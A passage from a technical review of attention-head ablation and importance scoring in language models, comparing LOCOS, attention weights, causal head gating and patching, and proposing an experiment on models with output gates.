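| Wu and colleagues' score, from literal copying | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| LOCOS with attention weights in place of $\phi_{ij}$ | – | 0.148 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Performance on factual recall and simple arithmetic also stayed near its usual level when the LOCOS heads were disabled, so these heads are not important for every task.

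The last row of the table is the most useful for comparing measures because it keeps the subtraction and changes only what the score measures. On Qwen3-8B, roughly half of LOCOS's advantage over Wu and colleagues' score comes from the subtraction and averaging, and the other half from accounting for what the head writes. The benefit of accounting for what the head writes varies across the other models. It is large in Qwen3-32B, where disabling 50 heads lowers the model's score to 0.077 when the heads are selected by LOCOS and 0.346 when they are selected by attention. It is also clear in Gemma-3-12B, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B show little difference. In Gemma-3-27B, selecting by attention has the larger effect, with 20 heads disabled lowering the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

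One possible reason for the reversal is that LOCOS, like other direct logit attribution, leaves out what later layers do with a head's contribution. Gema and colleagues tried a learned linear correction for this. The correction closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads but made the choice of the first few heads worse, so this omission doesn't fully explain the reversal.

Gema and colleagues call their intervention mean ablation, but they replace the head's query with an average query, not its contribution with an average contribution. (An appendix describes setting the queries to zero instead.) The head then attends without regard to what is relevant to the current token, and still writes the resulting mixture of values. This tests whether the head's selective attention matters. It would not change a gated head's gate unless an earlier change altered the gate's input.

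On two other long-text benchmarks, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads did more harm than disabling either random heads or Wu and colleagues' heads in only 6 of 12 model-benchmark pairs. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, disabling Wu and colleagues' heads did more harm in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B. A task that mixes copying with inference probably needs both kinds of head.

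### Gates fitted to a frozen model

Scores like these need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, let an optimiser look for the useful heads. They take a trained model, freeze its weights, and multiply each head's output by an adjustable number $G_h$ between 0 and 1. Then they fit these numbers to a task by minimising

$$-\sum\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_h\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

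The first term is the usual loss for predicting the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The second, in which $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid with its extremes cut off, pushes all the numbers gently towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Nam and colleagues fit the numbers in both ways, and call the results $G^+$ and $G^-$:

| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
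|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A head that stays on under pressure to switch off is helping with the task, and a head that stays off under pressure to switch on is getting in the way. If the pressure alone decides, the head doesn't matter. (The text of the paper gives the irrelevance score as $G^-(1-G^+)$, which would be zero for a clearly irrelevant head. The formula in the table, which is also theirs, fits the definition.)

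These fitted gates differ from the output gates in Qwen3-Next or Step 3.5 Flash, although both multiply a head's output just before the output projection. A fitted gate is a probe with one value for a whole task, and the model never trained with it. If it is near zero, the model does the task at least as well without the head, whereas an output gate near zero suppresses the head only at a single token. In a model with output gates, one could fit $G_h$ on top of the output gate $g_i$, and the head would write $G_h\,g_i$ times its ungated contribution.

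Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They checked the scores by switching heads on and off in order of score. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right text, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads did almost nothing. With 0.5 as the cutoff, the heads divided like this:

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
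|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

The method also agrees reasonably well with activation patching. Heads that patching identified as important for simple word tasks and for abstract patterns had much higher facilitation scores than other heads in the same model. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head that matters in one fit can look irrelevant in another.

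### When heads compensate or interfere

The main objection to ablation is that a head's role may depend on which other heads are active, as the variation between fits suggests. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits, yet in the syntax task, no model had more than 1.5% of heads that were facilitating in all ten. Some of this variation may be noise in the fitting, but Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role does depend on the others and that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

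Two imaginary heads, D and E, show what this does to ablation. The numbers are the score of the right answer:

| How the heads are related | Both present | D removed | E removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D adds 3 and E subtracts 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

In the first row, removing D or E alone would have no effect, though the answer depends on them. In the second row, each head gets credit for the whole answer. In the third, removing either head alone has a large effect, but removing both changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng add the case of backup heads, which become active only after another head is removed, so ablation shows redundancy that the model doesn't use in normal operation.

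No score for single heads can match all of these results. This may explain why LOCOS and activation patching share few of their top heads. Gema and colleagues patched single heads from a normal run into a run with a missing or scrambled needle. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, two were also in the LOCOS top ten for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. They describe the LOCOS heads as important collectively, but not necessarily individually. The overlap may also be small because LOCOS misses contributions that later layers transform.

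Compensation can also make it hard to tell a good score from a mediocre one. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) propose an influence score for a small classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model. The score multiplies a head's direct push towards one verdict by the head's share of its layer's output and by the layer's share of the total. Removing the six heads with the highest influence on correctly detected attacks lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 0.014, while removing heads chosen by their push alone lowered it by 0.009. For harmless prompts that the classifier passed correctly, the order reversed, with drops of 0.009 for the influence score and 0.015 for push alone. Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate. The results don't favour either score, because the differences are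 small and come from a single model.

In gated models, later layers can also compensate for a removed head through their gates. They compute these gates from the residual stream, which the removal changes, so a gate that is usually closed may open. Heads in the same layer can't respond to the removal, because they all read the stream before the layer adds to it. One can test for compensation through the gates by removing the head twice, once normally and once with all later gates held at their original values. If the damage is greater with the gates held, changes in the gates were part of the compensation.

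### Tasks and replacement values

The fitted gates also show how much a head's importance depends on the task, even when the right answer stays the same. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to keep a model's ability to learn a word task from examples while removing its ability to follow instructions. On a task left out of the fitting, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples and from 98% to zero when it gave an instruction. Evidently, many of the heads the model needed to follow the instruction were unnecessary for learning from the examples. The two abilities separated less cleanly on some other tasks, so they probably share some heads.

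Researchers should therefore report an importance score with its task, its measure of success and preferably its prompt format. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable, so removing a head can shift the probabilities considerably without affecting accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only single passes over such questions, and they warn that removing one wrong head could spoil the rest of a longer generated answer.

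The results depend on the replacement value, and there is no general solution to this problem. Zeroing can put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, and some of the damage then comes from that unusual state. Using an average usually creates a less unusual state, but the test then misses anything the head always writes. Patching uses a contribution from a real prompt, though it can be out of place in the new one, and the result holds only for that pair of prompts. If a head ranks high under all three methods, the choice of replacement probably isn't the reason. Disagreement between the methods is often informative, as with the head that writes the same vector into every text.

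### The comparison still to be made in gated models

The large language models in these ablation studies all lack output gates, and none of the studies discussed so far compares standard weights, gate-weighted attention and contribution lengths with the effects of ablation in a large gated model. The results from ungated models suggest that contribution length, measured after the gate, would be best for finding heads to remove, and that a logit-based score would be best for finding the heads a task needs. It is an open question whether multiplying attention by the gate makes it match causal importance much more closely.

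The experiment could use released models, with Step 3.5 Flash for headwise gates and Qwen3-Next for elementwise ones. Qwen3-Next has few softmax layers, which limits how many heads can be removed, and its other attention layers might compensate for some of the removals.

The scores should come in pairs that differ in one thing, so that any improvement has a clear cause:

| Pair of scores | What the second one adds |
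|---|---|
| Standard weight, gate-weighted attention | the gate |
| Length of the projected output before the gate, length after it | the gate |
| Gate-weighted attention, length of the token's term | the length of the projected value |
| Length of the token's term, its contribution to the logit | the direction |

A needle task suits this comparison because the relevant source tokens are known. For each head, the experimenter would record the scores at the answer position, then remove the head there in three ways: setting its output to zero, replacing its output after the gate with an average, and patching in its output from a prompt without the needle. The outcome should be the change in the log-probability of the right answer, which registers effects too small to change the answer. Removing heads in groups as well as singly would show how much other heads mask the effect of a removal by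 compensating for it, and removing random heads from the same layers would provide a baseline. A second task without retrieval would show which results are specific to needle tasks.

Most heads will probably have low values on every score, so a correlation over all heads would mainly reflect how well the scores identify those heads. Heads on which the scores disagree are more informative. One could collect several hundred pairs like A and B from the earlier examples, with both heads in the same layer and measured at the same token. In each pair, A would have the larger standard weight on the needle and B the larger gate-weighted attention. If removing B does more damage in a clear majority of pairs, multiplying by the gate improves the ranking. If the split is close to even, multiplying by the gate isn't enough to rank heads, and one would have to measure what they write.
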